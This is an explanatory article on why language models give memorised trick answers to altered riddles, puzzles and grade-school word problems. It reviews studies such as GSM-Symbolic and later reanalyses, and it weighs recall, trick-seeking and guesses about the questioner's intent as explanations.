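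Alternative answers matter, for example, in the riddle of a cowboy who rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The usual explanation is that his horse is called Sunday, but he could also have arrived just after midnight and left later that morning. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which the one-night stay already explains. Under the more generous method, it is also correct to answer that the horse is called Sunday and that he left on a Monday, since nothing in the question rules this out.

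The list of alternatives is still incomplete. In another riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and can have one each, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. The altered version has four fish, and the only accepted answer is that there are four people. But three people could also have one fish each, with one left over. A model that gives the old answer has probably recalled it, but the answer is not logically wrong.

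Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the models' answers and agreed closely with a person who independently scored 240 of them. Two people scored all the human answers. Scoring errors are therefore unlikely to explain much of the large difference between people and models.

### What "inventive reasoning" measures

The researchers class the main accepted answer as literal rather than inventive for five of the 30 original riddles. For example, the answer to what looks and acts like a cat but is not a cat is a kitten. A solver that always gave the main accepted answer would therefore give inventive answers to 25 of the originals, or 83 per cent, and to none of the altered riddles. The models gave inventive answers to almost exactly that share of the originals, 82.7 per cent, but also to 49.7 per cent of the altered riddles. People's share fell from 63.3 per cent on the originals to 11.6 per cent on the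 altered riddles.

The name "inventive reasoning" is misleading, because an answer counts as inventive however the solver arrived at it. The riddle "Has keys but can't open locks" describes a piano. If a model also answers "a piano" to the altered version, "Has keys and can open locks", that counts as inventive even if the model remembered the answer from the original. About 91 per cent of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles counted as inventive. The models therefore kept giving trick answers, but it is unclear from this figure whether they recalled old tricks or invented new ones.

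### Recall, a search for tricks or a guess at a slip

A wrong answer can also come from a reasonable guess about what the questioner meant. One riddle says that the year ends on 31 December and asks what the end of Christmas is. The answer is the letter s. The altered version asks when the end of Christmas is, and the accepted answer is 25 December. Someone who knows the original riddle might assume that the questioner misquoted it, and answer "the letter s" to be helpful.

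The three explanations predict different results if the experimenter changes the riddle or the prompt:

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The model recalls the stock answer | Its wrong answers match the original solutions, and become rarer when the same question has unfamiliar wording |
| The model looks for a trick in anything that resembles a riddle | It invents tricks even for new questions in riddle form that have no famous original |
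| The model assumes that the question contains a slip | It makes fewer mistakes when told that the wording is exact, or its working mentions the change and dismisses it |

Fascendini and colleagues found some evidence of recall. They gave each model the first 40 per cent of each original riddle's words and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This pattern fits recall of the stock answer well, whereas a general habit of looking for tricks would not obviously make a model worse on altered versions of the particular riddles it could recite.

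The published analysis does not report how many wrong answers matched the original solutions. That count would be the most direct way to separate recalled tricks from new ones. All the altered riddles also had an original on the web, so none of them could test the search for tricks separately from recall.

The study also does not show whether the models guessed that the changed detail was a mistake. The instruction to give one definitive answer discouraged them from querying the question. A reply such as "a piano if you meant 'can't', otherwise a locksmith" would have been marked wrong or excluded as ambiguous.

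Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that looking for a trick is sensible because most questions in this form contain one. They reply that the models would still be responding to a question's form instead of its content. That is fair, but the objection affects how the error should be classified, because a solver that expects a trick has learnt something general about riddles instead of memorising 30 answers.

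### The same logic in unfamiliar words

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made small changes to 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious. To test for recall, they also reworded 64 of these easy versions in unfamiliar terms, keeping the logic but changing the setting.

In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The question is whether they can all end up the same colour. Each meeting either leaves the difference between two colour groups unchanged or changes it by three. For all the chameleons to match, two groups must both reach zero, so the difference between them must be a multiple of three at the start. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, so the chameleons cannot all end up the same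 colour.

The easy version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all 47 chameleons end up maroon. The reworded version has 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, who change allegiance in the same way. The Spurs and Arsenal fans can pair off, so the answer is again yes.

The models did well on the famous puzzles but poorly on the easy versions. Every model did better on the easy versions when the familiar wording was changed. This is strong evidence that memory of the originals caused some of the mistakes, because a model that couldn't follow the logic would have struggled with both wordings. The models often reused steps from the solution to the harder original, so they had remembered a method as well as an answer.

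A model's written reasoning can show whether it overlooked a changed detail or dismissed it. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) gives an example based on the puzzle in which a pair of rabbits multiplies according to the Fibonacci numbers. In the altered version, the pair is "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits stays the same. A non-reasoning model gave this answer. In its written reasoning, a reasoning model noted the condition, rejected the literal meaning as too trivial, and treated the rabbits as only temporarily infertile, then gave the usual Fibonacci solution.

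This example fits the third explanation better than simple recall, because the model had read the change and rejected it. The guess was still unreasonable, since "permanently" makes the meaning clear. One example cannot show how often this happens.

### Two models with similar recall

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were almost equally good at the original riddles, but on the altered ones they differed by about 50 percentage points even in the plain percentages, a gap too large to be due to chance. The recitation test rules out the explanation that Gemini knew fewer of the riddles. Each model recited 13 of the 30 almost word for word, and their continuations were about equally similar to the real text on average (0.70 for Claude and 0.65 for Gemini, where 1 is a perfect match).

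Gemini therefore seems to have learnt the stock answers but usually did not give them when they no longer applied. Nobody appears to have tested why. Its training might have included altered riddles, which researchers had already used to test earlier models. Alternatively, it might have learnt a general habit of checking memorised answers against the question. Newly written riddles would help to distinguish these explanations, because a model that had only learnt the published alterations should do worse on them.

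Reasoning before the answer is another possible cause. Fascendini and colleagues report that none of the models used extended reasoning, but they explicitly switched it off only for Qwen and kept the default settings for the rest. A repeat should compare both models' answers with reasoning explicitly switched on and off. Reasoning alone is unlikely to be enough, since the reasoning model in the rabbit example used its working to justify the familiar answer.

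### Why people did better without the trick

In 57.6 per cent of their wrong answers to the original riddles, people had taken the question literally and missed the trick. In the rest, they had looked for a trick but found one that didn't work. Fascendini and colleagues suggest that people interpret questions literally by default because inventing another interpretation takes more effort. They also cite an experiment in which children aged three to seven gradually learnt to tell questions that need an unusual interpretation from those that don't.

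The comparison with models has a serious weakness, because most participants had no memorised answer to give. Participants already knew the riddle in only 8 of 600 cases, and the researchers excluded those answers. The good results on the altered riddles therefore show that the form of a riddle alone rarely misleads people, but they don't show whether people can resist a memorised answer.

A fairer test would first teach people the original riddles and their solutions, then give them the altered versions later. They might well repeat "the letter s" without noticing that the question had changed. The existing results support only the narrower claim that people were much less likely than most models to give a trick answer to a plain question, and the models were far more likely to have seen the trick before.

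### New names and numbers in school problems

The best-known study of changed details in arithmetic is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). It turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of grade-school word problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. A model that had memorised the answer to a problem would still be right if only the names changed, but wrong if the numbers changed.

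A separate test used problems with an added clause that seems relevant but does not affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are slightly smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the small kiwis still count. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 subtracted the five and answered 185.

The table gives the share of correct answers for some of the 25 models tested.

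| | Original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion weights) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion weights) | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

New names and numbers had little effect on these models, and two did slightly better. Changing only the names mattered less than changing the numbers, as one would expect if a model had memorised some answers. Adding an irrelevant clause hurt performance far more. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

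### Larger numbers and small samples

The evidence that new names and numbers lower scores is weaker than it first appeared. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the 50 new scores for each model with its score on the original 100 problems, and their test treated that original score as exact. But a model that solves 85 per cent of such problems in the long run can easily score from 78 to 92 per cent on a random sample of 100. Desi Ivanova and colleagues raised this objection in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions, but do not think extensive statistical testing adds much to their main argument.

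Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated this part of the study with 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that allows some problems to be harder than others. Only eight models showed a significant change. The new problems contained larger numbers on average, and when the researchers adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight.

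When the models wrote a program and left the arithmetic to a computer, larger numbers no longer had a significant effect. This suggests that part of the original drop came from calculation errors. Only two models, Gemma 2 and Mathstral, had results that Długosz and colleagues could not explain without assuming reliance on learnt patterns. The reanalysis covered only small models from the original study, so it does not show how newer ones perform.

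### Does an irrelevant clause look relevant?

These criticisms do not cover the problems with irrelevant clauses, on which even o1-preview lost about 15 percentage points. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post, suggests that the models lost points because they reasonably assumed the extra information mattered. It reports a test of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their problems with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems.

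The new clauses lowered scores about as much as the original ones had. GPT-5.5 then classed only 117 of the new clauses, or 12 per cent, as truly irrelevant. On problems with these clauses, the models lost at most two percentage points, which could be due to chance. In one rejected clause, officials reviewed three of a basketball player's baskets and counted them as two points each instead of three, so a solver would be right to change the total. In an accepted clause, four of the boys were siblings of some of the girls, which doesn't affect the number of children.

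This is good evidence that the models did not turn every number into an operation, but weaker evidence that their other mistakes were reasonable. Language models decided which clauses were ambiguous, so they may have removed the ones that tend to mislead language models and kept the easy ones. When Claude Opus 4.6 did the same sorting, it kept 36 per cent, and the two models often disagreed, though the drop was negligible with either selection. People's answers to the same problems would provide an independent standard, but neither study tested people.

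A mistake is easier to excuse in some of the original examples than in others. A solver might wonder why one problem mentions small kiwis, but the question is only how many kiwis Oliver has. In another problem, Liam buys school supplies at stated prices, which were 10 per cent lower last year, and the solver has to work out what he should pay now. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview took off 10 per cent and got $261.90, which is what Liam would have paid last year, an interpretation ruled out by the word "now" in the question.

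Mirzadeh and colleagues also put eight solved problems in the prompt, each with an irrelevant clause that the solution ignored. A solver that was only unsure what the questioner wanted should have learnt from these examples to ignore such clauses. Llama 3 did no better with the examples, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. At least for these small models, a reasonable guess about what the questioner wanted does not fully explain the errors.

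### Where the wrong operation comes from

In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) looked for the source of such mistakes inside Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. They found that the model solves word problems in four stages, in successive layers. It drops details such as names, plans the operations, inserts the numbers and then calculates. For the kiwi problem, the plan would be to add the numbers for the three days.

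Qu and Gomes traced the errors caused by irrelevant clauses to the planning stage by copying internal activity from one problem to another. In the kiwi problem, the mistake would therefore arise when the model plans a subtraction, before it calculates anything. They also identified attention heads that counteracted the wrong plan. Strengthening these heads corrected about half of the failures without further training.

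This makes an arithmetic error an unlikely cause. It doesn't show whether the wrong plan comes from imitating similar school problems or from guessing what the questioner meant, because both would change the plan in the same way.
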